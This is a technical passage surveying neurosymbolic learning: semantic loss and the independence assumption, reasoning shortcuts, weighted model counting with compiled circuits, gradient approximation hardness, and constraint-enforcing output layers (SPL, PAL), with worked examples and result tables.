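Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the missing counterexamples instead. They represented the traffic light with pairs of handwritten digits, where 1 meant a light was on and 0 meant it was off. They trained the networks on 3,200 pairs, each labeled only by whether it obeyed the rule. For a pair that broke the rule, the loss was $-\ln(1 - \mathrm{WMC})$. With independent outputs, the networks learned to classify the individual digits almost perfectly. When the researchers left out the pairs that broke the rule, the networks classified every light as off.

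The pairs that break the rule help because both of their digits must be 1. Once the network has learned what a 1 looks like, it can learn to recognize a 0 from the mixed pairs.

Faronius and Dos Martires say that the 2024 criticism used a "truncated" version of the semantic loss, because in their view the original includes negative examples. But Xu and colleagues' definition has no term for negative examples. The term $-\ln(1 - \mathrm{WMC})$ is the semantic loss of the rule's negation, so the dispute is about what data are available. In the image experiments, every picture belonged to exactly one class, so no picture could serve as a negative example. Faronius and Dos Martires reply that the labelled examples prevent the problem in such cases, because the semantic loss is only one part of the total loss.

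Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) answered in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* with a task in which negative examples don't help. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every label correct. All 20 networks with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. A network that follows the rule with the wrong concepts, as these did, has learned a reasoning shortcut. Both readings fit the data equally well, so a well-calibrated network would give each a probability of 0.5.

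They also compared independent outputs with two models that can represent dependence between the digits. One has a separate output for each pair of digits, and the other predicts the second digit based on its prediction for the first. They trained each model with the semantic loss and with a "spreading" loss, which favours equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the label. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its digits and its accuracy, in percentage points.

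| Model | Loss | Traffic light: digits correct | Traffic light: calibration error | "Do they differ?": labels correct | "Do they differ?": calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | semantic | 99.9% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 55.0 |
| Independent outputs | spreading | 46.3% | 30.2 | 51.5% | 28.7 |
| One output per pair | semantic | 69.3% | 29.7 | 99.7% | 45.0 |
| One output per pair | spreading | 75.7% | 0.8 | 99.7% | 6.6 |
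| One digit after the other | semantic | 99.9% | 0.1 | 99.9% | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other | spreading | 88.8% | 15.0 | 99.9% | 10.2 |

On the traffic light task, making the outputs independent did no harm, as Faronius and Dos Martires had found. On the second task, the semantic loss produced overconfident models whether or not their outputs were independent. Good calibration required both dependent outputs and a different loss. No combination of output type and loss was best on both tasks.

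Both sides agree that neurosymbolic methods don't have to assume independence. DeepProbLog, a programming language that takes some of its probabilities from neural networks, starts from independent choices, but a programmer can add variables that make the results depend on each other. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) concludes that the criticism applies only to models that impose independence. Van Krieken and colleagues accept that programs can be extended this way but point out that people rarely do so, especially on benchmarks where the program is fixed.

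### How much it matters in practice

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that fills in its concepts over several steps. The model treats concepts as independent within a step, but each step depends on the concepts already filled in, so the concepts in the final answer can depend on one another.

When the data determine the concepts, the diffusion model is only slightly more accurate than a method with independent outputs. In one test, networks learned to read digits with only the sums of two numbers as labels. With 15-digit numbers, the diffusion model got 77.3 per cent of the sums right, and a comparable approximate method with independent outputs got 76.8 per cent.

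The difference was large on two versions of the addition task designed so that the sums don't reveal all the digits. On the first, a network trained with the semantic loss got 99.6 per cent of the sums right but only 42.9 per cent of the digits, with a calibration error of 70.6. The best-calibrated version of the diffusion model got 99.1 per cent of the sums and 71.2 per cent of the digits right, with a calibration error of 4.6. On new combinations of digits, it got 28.3 per cent of the sums right, compared with 0.5 per cent for the network trained with the semantic loss. On the second version, the diffusion model was again far better calibrated, but both methods got almost every new combination wrong.

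The only realistic test of this kind used pictures from a dashboard camera. The networks had to decide whether actions such as driving on or turning were allowed, and they learned concepts such as the state of a traffic light only through the rules. Performance is scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Actions | Concepts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog with independent outputs | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
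| Diffusion model | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |
| BEARS, an ensemble of networks | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |

Each network in the BEARS ensemble has independent outputs, but averaging several networks that disagree can express uncertainty that a single one can't. Van Krieken and colleagues developed the diffusion model, yet the simpler ensemble was slightly better on concepts and calibration. Independence did not worsen the choice of actions, where DeepProbLog scored highest, but it made the network's description of the scene less reliable. This matters if a driver or an engineer uses that description to judge whether the decision was sound.

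## Computing the weighted count fast enough to train

The semantic loss needs a weighted count and its derivative with respect to every output, for each example at each training step. Adding up assignments one by one takes far too long, since a rule over 41 variables has $2^{41}$ assignments, about 2.2 trillion, and a training run may need millions of counts. Exact counting is #P-complete, so there is almost certainly no method that is fast for every rule. But the rule stays the same during training and only the probabilities change, so one can do the hard part once, before training starts.

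### Traffic rules with 41 labels

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) has a rule set of this size, with 243 rules for a dataset of 22 driving videos. Each box around a road user or traffic light has some of 41 labels, which describe the object's type, action and location. Most of the rules (214) forbid a pair of labels from appearing together, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Another requires anything crossing the road to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Only 4,985,868 sets of labels obey all the rules, about two in every million possible sets.

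The researchers ran six detectors trained on the videos without the rules. A detector scores every label and assigns those whose score exceeds a threshold. More than 90 per cent of the predictions broke at least one rule at every threshold tested, and the share reached 99 per cent at a threshold of 0.9. All six detectors sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green.

These percentages may make the detectors look more dangerous than they are. Two of the rules require labels instead of forbidding them. Every box must be labelled as a type of road user or a traffic light, and everything except a traffic light must also have a location. A box without any labels breaks exactly these two rules, and most predictions broke about two, so many of the violations may be missing labels rather than contradictory ones.

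Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained the detectors with fuzzy-logic losses. Accuracy usually improved a little, but the number of rule-breaking predictions did not fall significantly. To guarantee that the rules held, they corrected each prediction afterwards with a MaxSAT solver, which finds the change with the lowest total penalty that satisfies every rule. Each correction took about a millisecond. Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors slightly less accurate, but they avoided this by setting a higher penalty for changing the labels that a detector usually gets right. They did not try a loss based on weighted counting, which would require a fast way to count over 41 variables.

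### Circuits that make counting easy

Knowledge compilation translates a rule into a Boolean circuit. The circuit's inputs are variables and their negations, and its gates compute "and" or "or". We want a circuit that outputs the weighted count when we replace every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition. The circuit after this replacement is called an arithmetic circuit.

Most ways of writing a rule don't allow this replacement. Take "exactly one of $a$, $b$ and $c$", written as clauses:

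$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\neg a \lor \neg b) \land (\neg a \lor \neg c) \land (\neg b \lor \neg c).$$

With the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 from the three-class example, the replacement gives $1.1 \times 1.1 \times 1.2 \times 1.5 = 2.178$, which can't be a probability. A compiler would produce something like this instead:

$$\big(a \land (\neg b \land \neg c)\big) \;\lor\; \big(\neg a \land ((b \land \neg c) \lor (\neg b \land c))\big).$$

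This circuit is decomposable, meaning the inputs of an "and" gate never share a variable. For example, the gate with $a$ as an input joins it to a part that contains only $b$ and $c$. The two parts are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. We can't do this with the four clauses above because they share variables.

The circuit is also deterministic, meaning that no two inputs of an "or" gate can be true at once. One input of the outer "or" requires $a$ to be true and the other requires it to be false. The inner "or" splits on $b$ in the same way, so adding the probabilities counts no assignment twice. The clause $a \lor b \lor c$ is not deterministic, and its sum of 1.1 counts some assignments two or three times.

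Finally, the circuit is smooth, because the inputs of each "or" gate mention the same variables: $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the outer gate, and $b$ and $c$ for the inner one. The cat-and-dog rule compiles to $A \lor (\neg A \land B)$, which isn't smooth because the first input doesn't mention $B$. With probabilities as weights, the circuit still gives the correct $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, because the weights of $B$ and $\neg B$ add up to 1. But if we set every weight to 1 to count the models, we get 2 instead of 3. Replacing the first input with $A \land (B \lor \neg B)$ makes the circuit smooth and corrects the count.

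### One pass up and one pass down

We compute the count by working up from the inputs to the output, then compute the derivatives by working back down from the output, whose derivative is 1. An addition passes its derivative unchanged to each input. A multiplication passes each input the multiplication's derivative times the values of the other inputs.

| Part of the circuit | Value, going up | Derivative of the count, going down |
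|---|---|---|
| $\neg b \land \neg c$ | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.6 |
| $b \land \neg c$ | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.4 |
| $\neg b \land c$ | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.4 |
| inner "or" | 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38 | 0.4 |
| branch with $a$ | 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.336 | 1 |
| branch with $\neg a$ | 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.152 | 1 |
| outer "or" | 0.336 + 0.152 = 0.488 | 1 |

The derivative for the input $a$ is 0.56, and for $\neg a$ it is 0.38. Raising the probability of $a$ lowers that of $\neg a$ by the same amount, so the derivative for the first output is $0.56 - 0.38 = 0.18$. The input $\neg b$ feeds two gates, so its derivative is the sum $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$. The derivative for the input $b$ is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so the second output's is $0.32 - 0.56 = -0.24$. The third output's is $-0.26$. Dividing by the count and reversing the sign gives $-0.37$, $0.49$ and $0.53$, the same derivatives of the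 semantic loss as before.

Each pass visits every connection once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the circuit. The downward pass is ordinary backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in neural networks, and it can continue into the network's layers. Without the downward pass, we would need two extra counts for every variable.

### Which rules stay small

Many compilers search much like the propositional part of an SMT solver, except that they don't stop at the first model. They pick a variable, explore both of its values and record an "or" gate for the choice. When the remaining formula splits into parts that share no variables, they solve the parts separately and join them with an "and" gate. They also store every part they have solved and reuse it if it comes up again.

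For "exactly one of $n$", the circuit only has to track whether a true variable has already appeared. This takes about four gates per variable, so a rule over 100 classes needs around 400 gates, even though it has $2^{100}$ assignments. A circuit stays small if the rule splits into nearly separate parts, or if a short summary of the earlier choices is enough to decide the rest. It can grow exponentially if many variables interact and no order of choices separates them.

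A circuit that is decomposable and deterministic, and negates only single variables, is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF). The compiler d4 produces d-DNNFs. A sentential decision diagram (SDD) is a d-DNNF that divides the variables according to a fixed tree. Logically equivalent rules compile to the same SDD if they use the same tree. This extra structure can make the circuit larger.

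*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) gives circuit sizes for several common tasks. The rule for a valid 4-by-4 Sudoku needs 2,408 nodes, the one for paths on a 4-by-4 grid needs 6,610, and the one for paths on the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps needs 1,110,234. For adding numbers written as images of digits, the circuit grows from 776 nodes for one-digit numbers to 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. This is partly because each possible sum needs its own output, and there are 19, 199 and 1,999 possible sums.

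Compilation is #P-hard, so some rules never yield a usable circuit. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate written descriptions into rules, then compiled the rules into SDDs. They adapted an existing collection of constraint problems for their tests but had to leave out those whose circuits became too large.

### Running circuits on graphics processors

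Even a compiled circuit can slow training. GPUs are fast when they perform the same operation on large blocks of numbers, but the connections in a logical circuit are few and irregular. The usual programs evaluate one node at a time, which is often slower on a GPU than on a CPU.

KLay rearranges the circuit into layers whose nodes a GPU can process in parallel. It places each node one layer above its highest input. If a connection would skip a layer, KLay adds a node that passes the value on, so each layer depends only on the one below. It also merges identical parts of the circuit. Computing a layer then takes two operations that standard machine-learning libraries provide. The first collects the required values from the layer below, and the second adds or multiplies them in groups.

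The table gives the time in milliseconds for one upward and one downward pass, on a single example and on a batch of 128.

| Task | One example: node by node, CPU | One example: KLay, GPU | 128 examples: node by node, CPU | 128 examples: KLay, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 17 | 0.46 | 22 | 3.0 |
| Grid paths, 4 by 4 | 46 | 0.49 | 55 | 2.5 |
| Hierarchy of labels | 127 | 1.0 | 122 | 8.8 |
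| Warcraft maps, 12 by 12 | 11,485 | 1.6 | 12,226 | 73 |

On the Warcraft maps, KLay was about 7,200 times as fast for one example and 170 times as fast for a batch of 128. The second figure is more relevant to training, which normally uses batches. A caption in the paper labels the single-example timings as a batch of 128, but the appendix corrects this. Evaluating the Warcraft circuit node by node took 12 seconds per batch. With KLay, the circuit took about as long as the neural network, so it no longer dominated the training time.

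Maene and colleagues also used KLay inside DeepProbLog. One pass through the training data for one-digit addition took 1.3 seconds instead of 242, and one for two-digit addition took 1.3 seconds instead of 323. Some of this gain comes from batching, which the existing version of DeepProbLog doesn't support. Bortolotti and colleagues used KLay for their semantic loss in 2026. KLay speeds up only the evaluation of a circuit, so it doesn't help when a rule can't be compiled into one.

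### Approximating the gradient is also hard

Gradient descent often works with rough gradients, so an approximation might seem good enough when a rule won't compile. In their 2024 study of hardness, Maene and colleagues prove that this doesn't avoid the difficulty. Each derivative is the difference between two counts, and conversely, one can obtain any count as a derivative by adding a new variable $t$ to the rule:

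$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi) = \frac{\partial \, \mathrm{WMC}(\varphi \land t)}{\partial w(t)}.$$

Any fast method for computing derivatives could therefore also be used to compute counts quickly. Computing the exact gradient is #P-complete, and approximating it to within a given relative error with a given probability of success is NP-hard.

Relative error is used because absolute error can be misleading. If the count is one in a billion, a method that always returns a gradient of zero has a tiny absolute error, but the network learns nothing from that gradient.

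Sampling from the network's outputs can still work once the network is confident. In a test on four-digit addition, gradients estimated this way became accurate after about 700 training steps. With larger rules, the network may never become confident enough. Suppose only one assignment obeys a rule over 1,000 variables, and the network gets 980 outputs right with certainty but leaves the other 20 at 0.5. The weighted count is then $2^{-20}$, so only about one sample in a million obeys the rule. The number of undecided outputs at which sampling still works doesn't grow with the size of the rule.

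Maene and colleagues propose an estimator called WeightME, which samples only assignments that obey the rule. It draws each model with a probability proportional to its weight. If $x$ has probability $p$ and is true in a share $q$ of the sampled models, the estimated derivative of the count's logarithm is

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

In the three-class example, the first class has 68.9 per cent of the weight of the valid assignments. With $q = 0.689$, the formula gives $0.689/0.6 - 0.311/0.4 \approx 0.37$. This is the exact answer with the sign reversed, because the loss is the negative logarithm. If 7 of 10 sampled models belonged to the first class, the estimate would be 0.42.

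The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the rule if knowing the rule holds changes the variable's probability by at least some fixed amount. Drawing the samples is the hard part. With the random parity constraints that approximate counters use, the number of calls to a SAT solver grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, but each call can still take exponential time.

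### How good the approximations are

The researchers compared WeightME with other methods on formulas from three years of a model-counting competition and on the ROAD-R rules. The weights started near 0.5, as they do in an untrained network. The scores below are cosine similarities, which measure how closely the direction of the estimated gradient matches that of the exact one. A score of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

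| Method | Competition 2021 | Competition 2022 | Competition 2023 | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Fuzzy logic, product version | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Best 100 partial assignments | timed out | timed out | timed out | 0.69 |
| 10,000 random assignments | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

WeightME had the best scores, but its samples came from a program that was chosen for speed and has no proven accuracy, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these results. WeightME also failed to finish some competition formulas within five minutes. None of the approximate methods that rely on a solver fully matched the exact compiler d4, though the comparison favours d4 because the researchers had chosen competition formulas that exact solvers could handle.

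A second experiment tested whether approximate gradients are good enough to learn from. It used 33 of the easier competition formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables, which exact solvers can handle comfortably. The only task was to adjust the weights until the formula was likely to hold, with no images or labels involved. None of the fast approximations did this consistently within 10,000 steps. Even when 90 per cent of the weights started out correct, every method failed on some of the formulas.

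Competition formulas are harder than many rules people would use in training, and Maene and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to every task. On ROAD-R, fuzzy logic gave nearly the right gradient direction and d4 could compile the rules exactly, so a developer with similar rules has little reason to approximate. The failures of approximate methods matter more for rules with hundreds of closely connected variables.

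### Bounds from an unfinished circuit

If compilation takes too long, one can stop it early and use the finished part. The models found so far form a circuit whose value is a lower bound on the count. *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, 2025) shows that this circuit's gradient can point the wrong way and adds a second circuit to correct it. The search also finds assignments that break the rule, and subtracting their total weight from 1 gives an upper bound.

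Their example is $(\neg x_1 \lor x_3) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. The search first sets $x_1$ to true, which forces $x_3$ to be true. It then sets $x_1$ to false and $x_2$ to true, which satisfies the rule. Suppose it stops there and never explores the case where both are false. With $p_i$ for the probability of $x_i$, we get these values:

| Circuit | Formula | Value | Derivative for $p_1$ |
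|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | $p_1p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2$ | 0.6485 | 0.15 |
| Upper bound | $1 - p_1(1-p_3)$ | 0.6535 | −0.35 |
| Average of the two | | 0.6510 | −0.10 |
| Complete circuit | $p_1p_3 + (1-p_1)(p_2 + (1-p_2)p_3)$ | 0.65175 | −0.175 |

The lower bound is within 0.5 per cent of the true count, but training on it alone would raise $p_1$ when $p_1$ should fall. The bound leaves out a case with weight $0.5(1 - p_1)$. This weight is small only because $p_1$ is close to 1, and it changes quickly with $p_1$. The gradient can therefore have a large error even when the gap between the bounds is small.

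Dierckx and colleagues prove limits on this error. Let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper bounds, $L'$ and $U'$ their derivatives with respect to a probability $p$, and $C'$ the true derivative. Then

$$(1-p)L' + pU' - (U-L) \;\leq\; C' \;\leq\; pL' + (1-p)U' + (U-L).$$

The average of $L'$ and $U'$ is the midpoint of this range, so its error is at most half the range's width. In the example, the range from $-0.35$ to $0.15$ contains the true value of $-0.175$, but it also contains zero, so it doesn't establish whether $p_1$ should rise or fall. The guarantee limits the size of the error but doesn't ensure that the gradient has the right direction. The researchers acknowledge this in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), a summary for general readers, and add that the bounds can be loose.

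The method, called LUBAC, treats the two circuits as separate training examples, so existing software can use them without changes. Building both circuits took at most 40 per cent longer than the search alone, and usually hardly any longer. The experiments used LUBAC to learn the probabilities in three standard Bayesian networks from the answers to queries. The table gives the average error on new queries after up to 150 seconds of compilation per query.

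| Network | Before training | Lower bound only | Upper bound only | Both | Complete circuits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munin | 0.127 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Pigs | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| Water | 0.111 | 0.0083 | 0.0049 | 0.0047 | 0.0473 |

Using both bounds was clearly best on Pigs and about as good as the upper bound alone on Water, but the lower bound alone was much better on Munin. Training on Munin with both bounds hadn't finished after an hour, while training with the lower bound alone took 46 minutes, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference. More compilation didn't always help. On Water, using both bounds gave an error of 0.0007 after only 5 seconds of compilation per query.

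The complete circuits give exact gradients, but they did worst in this table because they covered fewer queries. The researchers left out every query they couldn't compile within ten minutes, which removed most of the training data for Water. Partial circuits let a model learn from all the queries, which seems to matter more than exact gradients.

AIhub's summary uses the ROAD-R traffic rules to introduce the method, but the experiments used neither those rules nor a neural network that processes images. The researchers list tests in complete systems of that kind as future work.

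## Output layers that enforce logical and physical constraints

Training with the semantic loss makes a network more likely to satisfy a constraint but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the original grid-path experiment, about 30 per cent of the answers still violated the constraint after training. An output layer can use the same weighted count to rule out invalid answers.

### From a penalty to a guarantee

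Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the network gives to a complete output $y$, and let $c(y)$ be 1 if $y$ obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The layer multiplies the two and rescales the result:

$$p(y) = \frac{q(y)\,c(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} q(y)\,c(y).$$

Every forbidden output now has probability 0, and the probabilities of the allowed outputs add up to 1. If $q$ treats the variables as independent, $Z$ is the weighted model count of the rule.

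A network that must choose exactly one of three classes might output 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Rounding each output to true or false selects no class, which breaks this constraint. The three valid assignments have weights of 0.224, 0.144 and 0.084, which sum to 0.452. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the classes probabilities of about 0.496, 0.319 and 0.186, so the layer predicts the first class.

Training raises the probability of the labelled answer, so the loss is

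$$-\ln p(y) = -\ln q(y) + \ln Z.$$

Since $-\ln Z$ is the semantic loss, this is the ordinary loss *minus* the semantic loss, whereas training with a penalty adds the semantic loss. The sign differs because the layer removes any probability the network assigns to forbidden outputs, so the network only has to learn which valid output is likely.

When an output layer enforces the rule, unlabelled pictures provide no training signal, because the layer's output already obeys the rule. This is a disadvantage when labels are scarce. The semantic loss relied on such pictures for its large gains with 100 labelled digits. The network also still needs the layer after training, since its own outputs may break the rule as often as before.

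However, the layer can express some uncertainty that independent outputs can't. Under "exactly one of two", the layer turns outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 into a probability of 0.5 for each valid answer, so training doesn't push the network towards either one without evidence.

### Multiplying two circuits

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) turns this formula into a replacement for a classifier's last layer. This layer, the Semantic Probabilistic Layer (SPL), represents $q$ and $c$ as two circuits.

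The circuit for $q$ is a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over all the labels from simple yes-or-no distributions by multiplying them and taking weighted averages. The network computes new weights for each input. The circuit for $c$ is the compiled rule, which returns 1 or 0.

Suppose cats and dogs tend to appear together, and every photograph shows at least one of them. We can let $q$ be the equally weighted average of two distributions in which cats and dogs appear independently. Each animal appears with probability 0.9 in the first distribution and 0.1 in the second.

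| Output | Probability under $q$ | Obeys the rule | Probability after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.41 | yes | 0.695 |
| only a cat | 0.09 | yes | 0.153 |
| only a dog | 0.09 | yes | 0.153 |
| neither | 0.41 | no | 0 |

Each animal has an overall probability of 0.5 under $q$. Two independent outputs of 0.5 would give each valid answer a probability of one third, which loses the information that the animals appear together.

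$Z$ is the average of the weighted counts for the two distributions: $0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.19 = 0.59$. This method works with any compiled rule. For more complicated circuits, the layer builds a product circuit, which requires $q$ and $c$ to be compatible, meaning that their multiplications split the variables in the same way. The product circuit's size is at most proportional to the sizes of the two circuits multiplied together, and one pass through it gives $Z$.

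A user usually wants only the most likely valid output. If the product circuit is deterministic, we can find this output by replacing every addition with a maximum and following the larger input at each maximum back down. In the compiled "exactly one" rule with outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the branch where the first class is true has a value of 0.336. The best assignment in the other branch has a value of 0.096, so the most likely valid output is the first class.

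An average of several distributions isn't deterministic, because two of them can support the same output. Suppose one distribution gives A 0.6 and C 0.4, and another gives B 0.6 and C 0.4. With equal weights, C is the most likely answer at 0.4, but the maximum method picks A or B because each has a single term of 0.3, while C has two terms of 0.2. The method still returns a valid output, though not always the most likely one. Ahmed and colleagues used this approximation for such circuits.

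They also describe a single-circuit version, which puts weights directly on the "or" gates of the compiled rule. For "exactly one of three", the outer gate might give 0.7 to the first class and 0.3 to the rest, and the inner gate might split the rest 0.6 to 0.4. The classes then have probabilities of 0.7, 0.18 and 0.12. Because each gate's weights add up to 1, the layer doesn't need to compute $Z$. But a simple rule compiles to a small circuit with few weights, so developers may have to add copies of its gates to represent complicated distributions.

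### How much better the answers are

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the grid, sushi and Warcraft tasks from the semantic-loss experiments. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely correct.

| Task | Ordinary training | Semantic loss | Semantic loss with entropy | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 5.6 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
| Sushi rankings | 1.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
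| Warcraft maps | 55.0 | 59.4 | not tested | 78.2 |

All of SPL's answers satisfied the constraints. On the Warcraft maps, it predicted slightly fewer individual squares correctly than the semantic loss (96.3 against 97.7 per cent), but its wrong answers were still complete paths with costs close to the minimum. The other two Warcraft results are higher than those in the 2024 study of semantic losses, but SPL's result is much higher than either set.

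These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from training with the layer. None of the competing networks had its invalid answers repaired after training, for example by replacing them with the most likely valid path. Some of SPL's advantage may therefore come from always giving a valid answer.

A second set of tests is more informative on this point because both methods always obeyed the rules. It used 12 datasets, each with 56 to 4,130 classes arranged in a hierarchy, so that anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". SPL beat an earlier network designed for hierarchies on 11 datasets and matched it on the other. On pictures of microscopic algae, SPL got 58.7 per cent of the label sets exactly right, compared with 48.2 per cent for the earlier network, but it got at most 8.0 per cent right on any of the eight datasets about gene functions.

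### When the rule itself is wrong

A rule might forbid a traffic light from showing red and green together. A detector whose output layer enforces this rule could never report a broken light that shows both. If the training data included such a light, the layer would give its label a probability of 0, and the loss would be infinite. A semantic loss would only penalize the label, so strong evidence could still outweigh the penalty.

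Bortolotti and colleagues put rules written by language models into SPL and measured how faulty rules affected the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the network finds. For one puzzle task, a language model's rule allowed only 2 per cent as many outputs as the correct rule, and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70. For the Warcraft maps, two language models wrote rules that allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct rule, but F1 fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

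The results are noisy, since some rules logically identical to the correct one also lowered F1 by up to 0.09. But rules that are too strict are likely to do more harm than loose ones, because a network can learn from examples to avoid an output that a loose rule permits but cannot learn to produce one that the layer forbids. A developer who is unsure whether a rule has exceptions is safer using a penalty or leaving the rule out of the layer.

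### Physical limits as formulas

The rules so far concern labels that are true or false. Rules about physical quantities also involve real numbers, but many need only linear inequalities and true/false conditions. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the outputs of two generators, each as a fraction of its maximum.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| A generator has a minimum and a maximum | $0 \leq x_1 \leq 1$ |
| Production matches a demand of $D$ | $x_1 + x_2 = D$ |
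| Output changes by at most 0.1 per step | $-0.1 \leq x_1 - x_1^{\text{before}} \leq 0.1$ |
| A running generator produces at least 0.2, and a stopped one nothing | $(\text{on} \land 0.2 \leq x_1 \leq 1) \lor (\neg\text{on} \land x_1 = 0)$ |
| During maintenance, the total is at most 1 | $\neg\text{maintenance} \lor x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ |

The last formula is the usual translation of "if A then B" into "not A, or B". These formulas belong to the same linear arithmetic that SMT solvers use to verify ReLU networks. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) proves that the outputs allowed by any such formula form a finite union of flat-sided regions.

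Suppose each generator's output is uniform between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. Their total must not exceed 1.5, or 1 during maintenance, which has a probability of 0.2. Without maintenance, the rule cuts a triangle with an area of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ off the unit square, leaving 0.875. During maintenance it leaves half the square. The total valid probability, a small case of weighted model integration (WMI), is

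$$Z = 0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.8.$$

To condition on the rule, we set the density to 0 wherever the rule fails and divide the rest by 0.8. The probability of maintenance then becomes $0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.125$.

Maintenance has become less likely because half of the cases with maintenance violate the rule, compared with an eighth of the cases without it. This makes sense if the network is predicting whether maintenance is under way. If an operator has already scheduled it, the rule should not change its probability. The developer should instead treat maintenance as an input and rescale the two cases separately, dividing by 0.875 without maintenance and by 0.5 with it.

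An exact balance such as $x_1 + x_2 = D$ has probability 0 under an ordinary density over both generators, because the outputs that satisfy it form a line, which has no area. The network can instead predict $x_1$ and calculate $x_2 = D - x_1$, provided the layer also keeps $x_2$ within its limits.

### A density that can be integrated exactly

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents a layer for such rules, the probabilistic algebraic layer (PAL). PAL uses the same formula as SPL, except that $q$ is a density over real numbers and an integral over the allowed region replaces the sum in $Z$. Training the network requires evaluating this integral for every example.

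PAL makes this fast by using a polynomial for $q$. A polynomial is a sum of simple terms such as $x_1$ or $x_1^2 x_2$, each multiplied by a coefficient. The network outputs the coefficients for each input, but the integral of each term depends only on the region, so PAL can integrate every term once, before training. Because a density can't be negative, PAL builds it from squared polynomials.

For the two generators without maintenance, let the network output $u$ and $v$ and use

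$$q(x_1, x_2) = (u + v x_1)^2 = u^2 + 2uv\,x_1 + v^2 x_1^2.$$

The integrals of 1, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ over the allowed region are 0.875, about 0.396 and about 0.245, so

$$Z \approx 0.875\,u^2 + 0.792\,uv + 0.245\,v^2.$$

$Z$ is about 1.91 when the network outputs $u = v = 1$ and about 0.33 when it outputs $u = 1$ and $v = -1$. Neither case needs a new integration. The formula for $Z$ is also easy to differentiate, so gradient descent can use exact gradients of $-\ln q(y) + \ln Z$.

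One polynomial may fit complicated data poorly. PAL can instead use a spline, which joins low-degree polynomials at points called knots.

The hard part is integrating the terms over a region that may be full of holes and corners. PAL does this in three steps:

1. An SMT-based solver splits the region into convex pieces, which have no holes or inward corners.
2. A second program cuts each piece into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
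3. For each simplex, the program evaluates the polynomial at a few fixed points and adds up the values with fixed weights. With enough points for the polynomial's degree, the result is exact.

For a polynomial of degree 1, one point is enough. The allowed region during maintenance is a triangle with an area of 0.5, and $x_1$ equals 1/3 at its centre, so the integral of $x_1$ is $0.5 \times 1/3 = 1/6$. Higher degrees need more points, but a GPU can process many points and simplices at once.

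The number of pieces in the first step depends on the solver. *SMT-based Weighted Model Integration with Structure Awareness* (Spallitta, Masina and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where six integrals are enough, but an earlier algorithm splits the problem into 24 cases. PAL uses the successor to that paper's solver, presented in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (Spallitta, Masina and colleagues, 2023).

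GASP!, the integration program by Kurscheidt and colleagues, was faster than LattE, an established exact integrator, on 263 of 270 standard WMI problems, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. Precomputing the integrals saved time in another test, with a polynomial of degree 12 and 10,000 data points. GASP! took less than 10 seconds, while estimating the integrals by random sampling took up to an hour. This problem has ten dimensions according to the paper's text, but two according to a figure caption.

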